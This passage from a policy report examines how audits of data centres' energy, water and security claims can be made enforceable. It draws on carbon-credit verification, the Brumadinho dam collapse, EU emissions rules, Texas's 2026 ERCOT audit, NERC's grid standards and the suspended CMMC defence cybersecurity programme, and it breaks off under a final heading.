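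Auditors describe their job more modestly than credit sellers do. Their trade association says they check whether a project followed the registry's rules, and that the integrity of credits "remains the responsibility of the program operator". An auditor can therefore do its job correctly under weak rules and still approve a worthless credit. Drilled describes an Indian project that claimed to have handed out at least 700,000 LED bulbs but listed only about 20 interviews with users and gave their locations only by state.

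### TÜV SÜD and the Brumadinho dam

In 2018, a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD declared that a dam near the town of Brumadinho was stable. The dam held waste from an iron mine owned by Vale, one of the world's largest mining companies. It collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 272 people, by the count Brazilian courts use.

Prosecutors allege that the engineers had calculated a safety factor of 1.09, while experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. A factor of 1 means a dam is only just strong enough to hold. TÜV SÜD denies legal responsibility for the collapse.

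Brazil's mining regulator could shut down a dam that had no valid declaration of stability, a kind of power that most data-centre audits lack. But Vale chose and paid the firm that signed the declaration. A refusal would have cost Vale far more than the audit fee, so it had a strong reason to press for a signature. If a government makes an audit a condition of a data centre's electricity connection, it should also stop the operator from choosing the auditor. Otherwise, the new penalty will mostly increase the pressure on the auditor to sign.

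#### The limits of accreditation

TÜV SÜD was a well-known group with accreditations for many kinds of inspection. But accreditation bodies review so little of a firm's work that they probably would not have looked at the file on this dam before it collapsed.

Eight years earlier, the UN had suspended another TÜV SÜD company for approving projects despite its own doubts. The suspension applied only to the CDM, so it did not restrict the group's dam inspections in Brazil. Different companies and engineers did the two jobs, so the first case doesn't prove anything about the second. Still, a regulator choosing an auditor for a dangerous site should ask about sanctions against any company in the auditor's group, in any field.

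#### The limits of liability

In 2020, prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, 11 linked to Vale and five to TÜV SÜD, according to Itabira Online. A dispute over which court should hear the case then lasted three years, according to Sete Lagoas' *Brumadinho cinco anos depois após crime ninguém foi punido*. In 2024, a court removed Vale's former chief executive from the case after finding no adequate grounds for charging him.

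Hearings over the Brumadinho collapse began on 23 February 2026, with 17 defendants including the companies Vale and TÜV SÜD, according to *Linha do tempo 2026* (2026), the federal court TRF6's record of its work. *Brumadinho tragedy case heads to court after seven years* (Costa, 2026) reported that month that nobody had yet been punished. The hearings are scheduled to end in May 2027, according to Itabira Online, so a verdict is unlikely until more than eight years after the collapse. The town of Brumadinho and relatives of a victim have also sued TÜV SÜD in Munich, Germany, where the case opened in 2021.

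An appeal court may overturn a verdict. Another mining dam, near Mariana in the same state, collapsed in November 2015. A court first acquitted its owner, Samarco, and the managers on trial. An appeal court convicted the company and three former managers only in 2026, almost 11 years after the disaster, according to Correio da Manhã (2026).

Vale reached a financial settlement sooner, agreeing in 2021 with the state of Minas Gerais and public prosecutors to pay 37.7 billion reais. A large operator may therefore take the threat of liability seriously. But an individual auditor deciding whether to sign faces an immediate risk of losing the client and a distant, uncertain risk of prosecution.

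Liability would be weaker still for most data-centre audits. A data centre that reports a false water figure may drain a town's wells slowly, without any single event that leads to a trial. If someone steals an AI model, investigators may never find out which failed control let the thief in. Oversight therefore has to rely mainly on checks made before anything goes wrong.

### How closely metered energy and water resemble EU emissions

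The EU system combines several conditions that the carbon-credit schemes mostly lack:

- The verifier checks something that happened, and usually has fuel bills or deliveries to compare with the operator's figures.
- A public authority approves the method of measurement before the year begins.
- The same authority can reject the finished report, even if the verifier accepted it.
- Every reported tonne has a price, and the government loses revenue if operators understate their emissions. Germany alone earned €5.5 billion from selling allowances in 2024.

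No one has tested these conditions separately, so we can't tell how much each contributes. Measurement alone is clearly not enough, because Gujarat's auditors also had to report physical quantities and many invented them. One difference is that a chimney reading takes a few minutes and leaves nothing to check it against later, whereas a gas supplier keeps its own record of every delivery to get paid.

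Some data-centre figures have a similar outside record, and others don't.

| Claim | Outside record | How close it is to EU emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity from the grid | The grid company's meter | Very close |
| Electricity from gas turbines on site | The gas supplier's deliveries | Very close |
| Water from the public supply | The water company's meter | Very close |
| Water from the site's own well | Often none | Weaker: needs a sealed meter and back-checks |
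| PUE | Covers the site's total energy but not its computing energy | Partly: someone must check the internal meters |
| Emissions avoided compared with another site | None | Not close: this has the same problem as carbon credits |

At a site like Stargate Abilene, an auditor could compare Crusoe's electricity figures with ERCOT's and the gas supplier's records. The PUE would be harder to check because it also depends on meters inside the building. The operator wants a low PUE, and a tenant that advertises its green credentials and a scheme owner that wants more members might want one too. If all three benefit from a flattering figure, their position is much like that of the buyers and sellers of carbon credits.

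Even the best-metered data-centre figures aren't subject to the EU system's other conditions. The EU's reporting rules for data centres don't require operators to get official approval for a metering plan or to pay a charge based on the figures they report. A regulator could easily require the plan. It could show where every meter sits, including whether the computing meter is upstream of the batteries, so the auditor wouldn't have to argue about it after the year had ended.

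## Checking whether a published framework can be enforced

The EU's emissions law defines which operators must report, sets the date and fixes a fine for every missing tonne. Many documents about data centres are vaguer. They have titles such as "pact", "accord" or "expectations", and a reader can't tell from the title whether anyone has to obey them. Six questions usually settle the matter:

1. Whom does it bind? At a shared site, a duty on the operator may not reach the tenant who holds the records.
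2. Which legal act binds them? A statute, regulation, permit or contract will do, but a public promise usually won't.
3. Who may demand evidence, and can the auditee refuse?
4. Who may enter the site, and does the visitor need the operator's consent?
5. What follows a failure? An operator will fear a lost grid connection much more than a critical press release.
6. When does the duty expire?

The answers to the six questions should come from the legal text, because announcements often use words like "must" for things that are optional. A framework without a legal act behind it can still matter if a loan or public contract depends on it, in which case the questions apply to that loan or contract.

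| | Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact | Australia's expectations | White House accord | US federal requirements | EU reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it binds | Companies that signed, by promise only | Nobody | Six companies, by promise only | Federal agencies with data centres | Operators with at least 500 kW of computing equipment |
| Legal act | None | None | None | A 2023 statute | A directive and a Commission regulation |
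| Who may demand evidence | An auditor working under contract | Officials, if a developer wants priority | An external auditor | The government's own auditors | National authorities |
| Who may enter | The auditor, with consent | Nobody, under this framework | Whoever the company admits | The agency; at a contractor's site, it depends on the contract | Depends on national law |
| What follows a failure | No certificate | No priority | Criticism | A critical report to Congress | National penalties for not reporting; none for a poor grade |
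| When it expires | When a company leaves | When the government changes its policy | When a company leaves | It expired in autumn 2026 | No fixed date |

### Five frameworks put to the test

#### The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact

The Pact's signatories have promised to meet targets for energy, water, recycling and the reuse of waste heat. According to the launch announcement in Irish Tech News, accredited outside auditors such as Bureau Veritas can certify a data centre, an operator or a specific tenant. From the following year, signatories would have to demonstrate compliance rather than just claim it. Francisco Mingorance, a Pact board member, said this marked an end to accusations of greenwashing, which was optimistic because the announcement included no penalty for a signatory that fails its audit or never has one.

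Bank lending could give the audit framework more force. If a bank made a cheap loan conditional on passing the audit, failing could cost the operator money. The Climate Neutral Data Centre Pact's *CNDCP Auditing Framework & Regulation Compliance Mapping* (2022) links the Pact's targets to the EU taxonomy, the legal definition of which investments count as environmentally sustainable. An operator that wants "green funding" on that basis must show that its whole data centre complies, and an independent body must check this at least every three years.

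Even then, the operator would have some room to negotiate. If it can't follow a recommended practice, it can explain why and use another that saves a similar amount of energy, but someone has to judge what counts as similar. The operator also needs its tenants to cooperate, and some tenants have refused to give their landlords figures even for the EU's compulsory reports.

#### Australia's expectations

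On 23 March 2026 the Australian government published five expectations for developers of large data centres, which include paying a fair share of grid costs, securing new renewable power and using recycled or non-drinkable water where possible. Pinsent Masons' *Australian government unveils prioritised support for 'national interest' data centres* explains that the expectations create no new legal obligations. Yet the law firm later writes in the same article that the framework "places obligations on operators" to invest in the workforce, which shows how easily readers could mistake the expectations for legal requirements.

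The government offers priority in the approval process. If an ordinary approval took 18 months and a priority one took 12, a developer could gain six months by promising to cool its servers with recycled water. It would lose nothing by breaking that promise later, unless the approval had made recycled water a condition. Data Centres Australia, an industry body, complains that the framework has no clear assessment criteria. An auditor would have the same problem, since the framework states no level of water use to test against.

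#### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding". At Stargate Abilene, it would apply to OpenAI but not to Oracle or Crusoe.

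#### The expired US federal requirements

The US government's requirements for its own data centres had statutory backing, and they have the clearest compliance figures of the five. A 2023 law required the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, to set standards. The office issued five requirements in January 2025, and agencies had until 14 January 2026 to meet them at the centres they ran themselves.

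The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that none of 21 agencies had fully met every requirement that applied to it. According to MeriTalk (2026), ten agencies fully met the requirement to make important decisions centrally, and ten fully met the requirement to monitor their centres automatically. Four fully met the security requirement, and two fully met the requirement to keep systems available. All five agencies with new data centres had only partly met the requirement to consider energy and water use when planning them. The GAO also found that some agencies' documents didn't support what they had reported about automatic monitoring.

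The requirements expired on 30 September and the law behind them on 1 October, before the GAO's report came out. The GAO therefore made no recommendations to the agencies but asked Congress to consider renewing or replacing the law. The requirements had applied in full to government-run centres for only eight and a half months.

Some contractors never had to meet the requirements. At a contractor's data centre, they took effect in January 2026 or at the next contract renewal, whichever was later. A two-year agency contract signed on 1 January 2025 would first have come up for renewal in January 2027, three months after the requirements ended. A data-centre law should last at least until inspectors have reported and operators have had time to fix any problems, and it should set a final date by which old contracts have to comply.

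#### The EU's reporting duty

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive does best on the six questions because it puts a legal duty on defined operators and does not expire after a year or two. But a regulator or buyer still has to read each country's law to find out who can inspect a site and how large the fines are.

The duty also covers only reporting, and even the planned rating scheme would not make a poor grade illegal. If the Commission's consultation leads to binding minimum standards, the answer to the fifth question will change. The answer to the first might not, because tenants would still have no duty unless the new law gave them one.

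### Why Texas ordered an audit

Texas used its control over grid connections, which developers urgently needed. By the summer of 2026, ERCOT, the state's grid operator, had requests for about 474 gigawatts of new connections, more than five times its record demand. About 90% came from data centres. Thomas Gleeson, who chairs ERCOT's regulator, the Public Utility Commission, had said in June that much of this load "will not actually come here".

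The state also knew little about how much water these sites would need. In April the commission had worked with the Texas Water Development Board to survey data-centre operators about water, cooling and electricity. Only 28 companies had replied by late August, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*.

Governor Greg Abbott had started a review before then. On 10 June he asked the commission and ERCOT for a joint memorandum on what they had done under their existing authority and where the law limited them (Office of the Texas Governor, 2026). The two bodies recommended new laws to clarify their authority over reliability and to make data centres register with them (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces PUC And ERCOT Actions Protecting Residential Ratepayers*).

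Abbott did not wait for the legislature, which next meets in January 2027. In a letter dated 3 August, Abbott (2026) ordered a "comprehensive verification and audit" of all data centres moving through the connection process, and gave the poor response to the earlier survey as a reason. Every project had to provide information on:

- tax breaks and other public money
- electricity use and any generation of its own
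- water use, water sources and cooling technology
- measures to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbours
- who owns and controls it

Any project that failed to comply "must be denied connection to the Texas grid".

### The two pauses

On the day of the letter, ERCOT stopped Batch Zero, its first attempt to study a large group of projects together. It had previously studied large requests one at a time, and often had to repeat its work when a new project changed the assumptions for earlier ones (Mondaq, 2026). ERCOT also stopped giving the final approval that lets a data centre or cryptocurrency mine of at least 75 megawatts start drawing power.

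The second pause affected some projects that were nearly ready. Utility Dive (2026) reports that 17 large users, mostly data centres, had passed every stage except the last. Together they would eventually need about 6.6 gigawatts. According to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm, the commission on 20 August approved ERCOT's requests to depart from its deadlines, so the delay had the regulator's formal approval as well as the governor's letter supporting it.

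On 14 September, Abbott also told the Water Development Board to enforce the state's water-reporting rules, including against developers that had ignored past surveys. On 21 September, he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality to halt permits for data-centre projects until ERCOT had finished its audit (National Law Review, 2026). The permit halt closed a possible way around the grid pause, because a developer that planned to power a site with its own gas turbines would normally still need an air permit.

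The permit halt ended first. On 13 November the governor's office told the environmental agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts. The agency was issuing permits again by 16 November. ERCOT had not yet reported its findings, so the state gave up one source of pressure before publishing any conclusion about whether the answers were reliable.

Some news stories then claimed that Texas had lifted its freeze on more than 1,800 projects. National Law Review found that this was only partly right, since there was no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. The 1,800 figure also counted requests in a queue. In September ERCOT had conditionally accepted 204 projects into the top tier of Batch Zero and 158 into a second tier, and had excluded 373.

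The pauses delayed companies that had answered every earlier survey just as long as those that had ignored them all. ERCOT had expected to finish the Batch Zero study by April 2027 but has since said it will miss that date. A state that wanted to copy Texas could set a deadline for survey answers and hold back only the projects that missed it.

### Two kinds of checks

The Texas "audit" combined a check on whether projects were real with a survey of their effects on the community.

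| | Eligibility verification | Community-impact survey |
|---|---|---|
| Projects covered | Those in Batch Zero, generally 75 MW or more | Data centres and crypto mines of 25 MW or more that are not yet running |
| Main subjects | Land, equipment, finance and expected demand | Water, cooling, noise, subsidies, power supply and ownership |
| Signed statement | Sworn statements by the developer and its utility | An attestation by the developer that its answers are accurate |
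| How ERCOT checks | Documents and some site visits | A consultant helps it find ways to verify some answers |
| What follows a failure | Disqualification from Batch Zero | A report to the commission and the governor |

To pass the eligibility check, a developer must show that it controls the land, for example with a lease or purchase agreement, and that it has orders or delivery schedules for equipment that takes a long time to obtain. It must also have posted $50,000 per megawatt, or $10 million for a 200-megawatt project, which should discourage companies from reserving power they don't expect to use. ERCOT also planned to visit sites due to start operating soon.

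ERCOT's *Large Load Integration* page has separate sworn forms for the developer and for the utilities that would connect it. Both the developer and the utilities must list the documents that support their answers. This is useful because the utility has its own records. If a developer swears that it has agreed to a 300-megawatt connection but the utility's documents show 200, ERCOT can find the conflict without a site visit.

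ERCOT had planned a similar check for later in the Batch Zero study. The governor's directive moved it to the start and added the community-impact survey.

The survey had more than 250 questions in nine sections, the last being the attestation. Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* reports that the survey went to 461 projects, 247 of at least 75 megawatts and 214 between 25 and 75 megawatts. The projects had until 12 October to reply. ERCOT said it would report any that didn't, but a commission spokesman would say only that the commission would deal with such cases one by one.

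Ed Hirs, an energy researcher at the University of Houston, called the survey "very, very intrusive" and thought its questions about finances and ownership went beyond what ERCOT needed to connect projects to the grid. His objection was reasonable as far as the grid is concerned. ERCOT can connect a site safely without knowing how bright its car-park lights will be, though it does need to know when the site will draw 200 megawatts.

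### What the regulators admitted in August

State regulators conceded at a Texas House hearing on 19 August that they had no explicit authority over the community-impact questions. They said they would rely on voluntary attestations from developers (Holland & Knight, 2026).

The law firm Holland & Knight has set up a trade association for Texas data centres, so its clients benefit if people think the regulators' powers are weak. But other evidence supports its account. KSAT's *Residents and industry leaders at odds over transmission lines at legislative hearing* (2026) reports that Gleeson compared the community survey to "a fact-finding mission". KXXV's *Texas House takes up data centers, controversial electric transmission line project* describes a House hearing where a representative asked whether either body was set up to review tax breaks and grants. Both bodies had already asked the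 legislature to clarify some of their powers.

Texas cities can use zoning to control what gets built, but most of the planned data centres would stand outside city limits, where counties usually can't block a development. If a data centre's loud cooling fans disturbed its neighbours, neither the grid regulator nor the county would have had clear power to make it reduce the noise.

Developers still had good reason to answer the water surveys sent by the commission and the Water Development Board. Officials from both agencies told a Texas Senate hearing on 1 September that the governor's August directive had in practice made replying a condition for future grid connections (Mondaq, *Texas Senate Scrutinizes Data Center Water Usage*, 2026).

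The threat worked because delay is expensive. If a developer has borrowed $2 billion at 7% interest to build a site, every month without power costs it almost $12 million in interest alone. Answering 250 questions might take a few employees several weeks. A developer that thought the noise questions were unlawful could perhaps have challenged them in court, but it would probably have lost more by waiting for a ruling than by answering.

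### The results so far

By 3 December 2026, 95% of the projects in the audit had replied, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage*. If the total was still 461, about 438 had replied and 23 had not. Most operators had ignored the April survey, which asked some of the same questions.

The grid connection was probably the main reason for the difference, but other things had changed too. Governor Abbott was now personally involved and had threatened penalties for ignoring the water survey, and data centres had become an issue in the November election. ERCOT's pause on final approvals covered only sites of 75 megawatts or more, which excluded the medium-sized projects. Even if all 23 missing replies came from those 214 projects, 191 of them, or 89%, had answered. They evidently didn't need a pause on their own approvals to take the survey seriously,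 though Abbott had threatened to deny a connection to any project that failed to comply.

ERCOT has had much less success getting permission to publish. It first promised to keep individual answers confidential and release only totals. It later asked the developers of more than 400 projects whether it could publish each site's energy use, water use, noise levels and GPS coordinates. By 3 December, the developers of only six had agreed. ERCOT then offered to publish each site's county instead of its coordinates, but refused to let developers choose which of the other facts to release.

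Developers have little to lose by refusing, because the state will not name those that do. Commissioner Courtney Hjaltman told them that publication would help them show they were good neighbours before the legislature meets. Security may explain some refusals, and the change to county-level locations will show how many. A developer whose site needs a lot of water also has an obvious reason to refuse, since it gains nothing from telling its neighbours.

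Statewide totals won't help those neighbours much, because a rancher who shares an aquifer with a planned data centre needs to know how much that site will pump. Even if 20 or 30 projects eventually agree, they will probably be the ones with the most flattering figures, so nobody should treat them as typical.

The audit was unfinished at the start of December. ERCOT is due to file two reports by 10 December, one on which projects remain eligible for Batch Zero and one on community impacts. The commission is due to discuss them on 17 December. In January, ERCOT plans to release the answers from projects willing to share them. Until the reports appear, it won't be clear how many answers ERCOT verified or how many projects it disqualified for false answers.

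The next steps also depend on the governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, who has promised a moratorium on data centres when she takes office. Legislators have already filed several bills to restrict data centres, and the legislature opens on 12 January 2027. Abbott's directives had no expiry date, but a successor can replace them, so they are a much less durable basis for an audit than a statute.

### A government survey, not a third-party audit

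Texas officials call this exercise an audit, but it isn't a third-party audit. ERCOT and the commission collected the information themselves and used a consultant for part of the checking. No independent auditor examined each project and gave an opinion on it.

The community survey also set no standard for projects to meet on most of its subjects, so a project could report that it would use a billion litres of drinking water a year and still have answered correctly. The eligibility verification is closer to an audit because ERCOT compares documents with written criteria, such as control of the land, and can disqualify a project that doesn't meet them.

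Most of the sites don't exist yet, which limits what even a good auditor can check. Suppose a developer forecasts that its site will use 300 million litres of water a year, and the site later uses 600 million. The forecast might have been a lie, or the developer might have changed the cooling system after a tenant asked for more powerful chips. An auditor could check today whether the forecast matches the cooling design, but someone has to read the water meter after the site opens to find out whether the forecast was accurate.

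By then, the state will have lost most of its leverage. A developer waiting for a connection will answer almost any question, but once the site is running, ERCOT can no longer threaten to delay its connection. The community survey covered only projects that had not yet begun to draw power, so at a site like Stargate Abilene, where some buildings are already in use, this kind of survey would reach only later expansions.

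### Writing audit rights into the connection contract

The commission's staff have proposed a contract that could preserve some of this leverage. On 5 November 2026 they asked for comments on a Standard Large Load Interconnection Agreement, which data centres and other large users would sign to connect to the ERCOT grid. The proposal is part of implementing Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law on large electricity users. Comments are due by 14 December, so the terms may change.

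According to National Law Review, the customer would pay the full cost of its grid connection equipment and a minimum bill based on its contracted peak demand. It would also have to disclose information that a commission rule requires, including water and energy data. ERCOT and the commission's staff could carry out audits and verification. In specified circumstances, ERCOT could reassign some of the customer's transmission capacity to someone else.

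This would clearly improve on the survey because the duty to provide evidence would come from a signed contract based on a statute and a commission rule, and it could continue after the site opened. ERCOT could then compare the 300 million litres in a developer's forecast with the 600 million on its water bill. A wrong forecast could also carry a penalty, since a data centre that lost 50 of its 200 megawatts would have to switch off a quarter of its load or find other power.

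The right to "verify" might mean only reading documents or also inspecting the site, so the final agreement should state whether ERCOT's staff can enter the site and how much notice they must give. It should also state whether ERCOT can reallocate a customer's capacity for reporting false water figures. If ERCOT can do so only when a customer uses less electricity than it reserved, it would have little means of enforcing the water disclosures.

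The parties to the contract would be the large customer and its utility, plus the transmission company where that is a separate business. At a site arranged like Abilene, the customer would probably be the company that runs the building, so the contract wouldn't directly bind the owner of the computers or the AI developer using them. It would still be enough to cover the site's total electricity and water use, but an auditor checking the PUE might still need the tenant's permission to measure the servers' energy use.

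Commission staff have also asked whether the agreement should bar customers from transferring it to another company. Data-centre projects often change hands, and a ban on transfers would make them harder to sell. If the commission allows transfers, it should require the buyer to accept in writing the audit duties and the seller's earlier disclosures. Otherwise, the new owner could argue that it isn't bound by the seller's water forecast.

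## Acquiring the legal power to enforce

Texas's proposed connection contract would carry legal force because a 2025 statute backs it. A government without such a statute can pass one, or it can give legal effect to rules a private body has already written. It can also make the audit a condition of something operators want from the government, such as a purchase, a permit, a tax break or an export licence.

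### Six routes compared

| Route | Who has to comply | Who escapes | Likely time | What the authority can withhold or impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute with its own regulator | Everyone the law names | Anyone it forgets to name, often the tenants | Years | Permission to operate; fines |
| Public approval of a private body's rules | Companies in the field the statute covers | Companies the private body hasn't registered | About four years for the US grid | Fines; orders to fix a fault |
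| Purchasing contracts | The government's suppliers, and often their subcontractors | Companies that don't sell to the government | More than six years for US defence cybersecurity | The contract and its payments |
| Permits and grid connection | The site's owner or operator | Tenants, and often sites already running | Weeks under existing powers, years if they need a new law | Permission to build; electricity |
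| Tax exemptions | Companies that claim the exemption | Companies that don't need it or have already used it | Often one legislative session | Future tax relief, and past relief if the law allows it |
| Export licences | Exporters, foreign buyers and foreign data centres | Most domestic sites; users of chips from elsewhere | Months under existing powers | New chips and licences |

A statute has the widest reach. At Stargate Abilene, one law could require Crusoe to report the electricity, Oracle to report the servers and OpenAI to report the computing that went into a model. But legislation is slow. The Texas legislature normally meets only every other year, so a bill that fails in spring 2027 would probably have to wait until 2029.

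A government can use a contract to enforce rules only if the supplier wants the business. Suppose a cloud company earns $1 billion a year from a site, including $20 million from one government agency. If complying with the agency's security rules and audit cost $25 million a year, the company would probably drop the agency, but it would almost certainly comply if the agency paid $300 million.

Perm
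its can apply to data centres that sell nothing to the government, but a permit condition normally has to serve the purpose of the permit. An environmental agency can require a site with gas turbines to measure its emissions, but it would struggle to justify using the same air permit to ask who can copy an AI model.

Tax exemptions can be worth much more than an audit costs. If an operator buys $2 billion of servers and the sales tax is 6%, an exemption saves it $120 million. A 2019 Illinois law offered such an exemption to large data centres on condition that they became carbon neutral or obtained a green-building certificate within two years. But an operator receives most of the benefit when it buys the equipment, so a state that discovers a false water report three years later needs a clause that lets it reclaim the tax.

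#### Export licences

US export controls still apply after chips are installed in a data centre. According to Mondaq (2026), even a foreign operator that only houses its tenants' servers may be liable if restricted chips or banned users are on its site. Most of the rules impose strict liability, so the government doesn't have to prove that a company knew it was breaking them. The civil penalty can reach about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, so the maximum for a $300 million shipment would be $600 million. In serious cases the government can also bar a company from receiving US technology, which would stop it from replacing its chips.

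This gives the United States unusual power over data centres abroad. Its 2025 deals with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia came with strict security and reporting requirements for some users. A licence could likewise require a yearly audit of who uses the chips. Abilene would mostly be exempt, because chips that a US company buys and uses in the United States need no export licence.

Export policy also changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have restricted how foreign sites used the chips after delivery. The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it, and according to Mondaq, companies are still waiting for a replacement. In December 2025 the administration approved exports of some advanced chips to China. A proposal in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would make exported chips report their location, which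 would give auditors better evidence, but only of where the chips are.

### How US grid standards became compulsory

For almost 40 years, American electricity companies followed reliability standards because they had agreed to. The body that wrote the standards, now called the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), had no power to fine anyone. It acquired that power in stages:

1. **1968.** Electricity companies founded NERC after a large blackout in 1965.
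2. **14 August 2003.** Power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a chain of failures cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada.
3. **April 2004.** A joint US–Canadian task force reported that companies had broken several of NERC's voluntary rules. It recommended compulsory standards with penalties.
4. **8 August 2005.** The Energy Policy Act became law. It told the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate electricity, to certify one organisation to write and enforce the standards.
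5. **20 July 2006.** FERC certified NERC, which had applied in April.
6. **16 March 2007.** FERC approved 83 of the 107 standards that NERC had submitted.
7. **18 June 2007.** The standards became compulsory, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. The limit has since risen with inflation.

The change to compulsory standards took less than four years, partly because NERC already had standards and people who understood them. Congress had considered making standards compulsory before the 2003 blackout without passing a law, so the blackout evidently mattered too. Wells run dry gradually, so data-centre regulators can't count on a similarly sudden event to prompt legislation.

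FERC kept final authority over standards and fines. NERC drafts a standard, and FERC either approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a particular subject but can't write the standard itself. NERC can propose a fine after giving the company notice and a hearing, but must file it with FERC, which can reduce or cancel it. A data-centre law could divide the work the same way, with an industry body proposing how to measure PUE and a public regulator deciding whether to accept the method.

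#### Large computing loads in 2025 and 2026

In July 2024 a power-line fault in northern Virginia caused about 60 data centres to switch to back-up power almost at once, leaving the grid with 1,500 megawatts more supply than demand. NERC's *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026) reports that planning studies had not predicted load losses like this. It also reports that NERC sent electricity companies recommendations in September 2025, and that their replies showed they generally lacked adequate procedures for these sites.

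NERC's board then voted on 16 April 2026 to issue a rare Level 3 alert, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NERC Signals Rare Level 3 Alert on Large Loads and Data Centers* (2026). NERC issued the alert on 4 May. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) attributes the alert to large computing sites cutting their demand or making it swing within seconds, which left operators little or no time to react.

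The alert called for seven "essential actions". One was for grid planners to list the technical data they need to predict how computing sites will behave. Companies had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer 33 questions by 3 August, but they faced no penalty for failing to carry out the actions themselves, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers From Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026).

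The alert also went to companies that run the grid, so NERC could not use it to enforce rules directly against data centres. E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid* lists transmission owners, grid operators and utilities among the recipients. NERC can enforce its standards only against companies on its register, which has had no category for large computing loads. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) proposes to create one. NERC would then need standards for the new category, which FERC would have to approve, according to E&E News.

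So even NERC, which had held compulsory powers for almost 20 years, had to begin with recommendations when a new kind of company appeared. If the plan succeeds, NERC will be able to check whether a data centre stays connected during a brief voltage drop. It won't gain power over the site's water use or the security of its AI models, because the 2005 law covers only grid reliability.

### How a defence cybersecurity audit reached contracts and then stopped

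The US Department of Defense has required contractors to follow 110 security rules since 2016 when they handle certain sensitive but unclassified information. For years it mostly relied on their word. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification programme, or CMMC, was meant to add outside checks. GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026) gives most of the dates:

1. **July 2019.** The department's inspector general reported that contractors did not consistently follow the rules.
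2. **December 2019.** Congress told the department to develop a consistent framework for its contractors' cybersecurity.
3. **March 2020.** The department chose a new private organisation, now called The Cyber AB, to approve assessment firms. A formal contract followed in November, under which the department pays it nothing.
4. **November 2021.** After complaints about cost and complexity, the department announced a simpler version.
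5. **October 2024.** It published the final rule establishing the programme.
6. **10 November 2025.** A second rule took effect and put CMMC into contracts. Self-assessments came first.
7. **10 November 2026.** Third-party assessments were due to start becoming a general contract condition.

Binding contract terms came more than six years after the inspector general's report. The 110 security rules were already in place, so the delay came from building and revising the system for checking compliance.

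The design had some sensible protections. Before The Cyber AB could authorise an assessment firm, government assessors had to test the firm's own cybersecurity. The government also reserved the most sensitive assessments for its own staff. In December 2025 The Cyber AB announced that it would hand the training and certification of individual assessors to ISACA, a professional association. This would separate the approval of firms from the approval of their staff.

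#### Too few assessors

By December 2025, The Cyber AB had authorised 92 assessment firms, and another 28 were at earlier stages of approval. There were 633 certified assessors, 290 of whom could lead an assessment.

The department buys from about 200,000 companies. It expected roughly 35% of its contractors to need a third-party assessment, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (2025). That would be about 70,000 companies. Each needs an assessment every three years, so assessors would have to complete about 23,000 a year, or about 250 for each of the 92 firms and 80 for each lead assessor. The department planned to phase in the requirement, but it would still have needed many more assessors within a few years.

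In March 2026, GAO warned that the department hadn't worked out what to do if private firms couldn't supply enough assessments. Officials replied that they could waive the requirement. GAO pointed out that frequent waivers could defeat the purpose of the programme.

#### The suspension

The Department of Defense suspended the second phase of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) on 13 July 2026. Its chief information officer blamed high costs, complicated timelines and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity", as quoted in Latham & Watkins' *What Defense Contractors Should Know About DoD Suspension of CMMC Phase 2*. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Procedures* (2026) told officials to ask only for self-assessments in new contracts and to remove third-party assessments from existing ones. The security rules stayed in force.

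On 3 September the department turned the suspension into a binding instruction to its contracting officers, which makes it harder to reverse, according to Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026). Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force reviewing the programme later outlined several short- and medium-term steps. But the second phase did not start on 10 November, and it was still on hold when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*.

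Cost was a problem for those contractors. One witness said his five-person company was quoted just under $200,000 for preparation, an outside assessment and any repairs it needed to pass. According to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026), the US Small Business Administration's estimates are much higher, at about $593,800 for a small firm that needs a third-party certificate and $388,600 for one that can assess itself. If the two kinds of firm are otherwise similar, outside assessment accounts for only about a third of the higher figure. The suspension doesn't remove the rest, which comes from meeting the security rules.

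The Cyber AB argues that the defence industry has already tried self-assessment and that it failed. The organisation exists to approve outside assessors, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But the inspector general's 2019 findings support its claim, as does a court settlement from June 2026. Logzone, a contractor, paid about $500,000 over allegations that it had given itself a nearly perfect score, which government auditors found to be far too high.

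The witnesses proposed marking sensitive information more accurately, which is a better solution than abolishing outside checks. If an agency marks a whole package of drawings as sensitive when only two of them are, every supplier that receives the package may need an assessment. A data-centre scheme can avoid this by listing the sites that need the most expensive audits and counting the qualified auditors before it sets a start date.

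#### What contracts can still enforce

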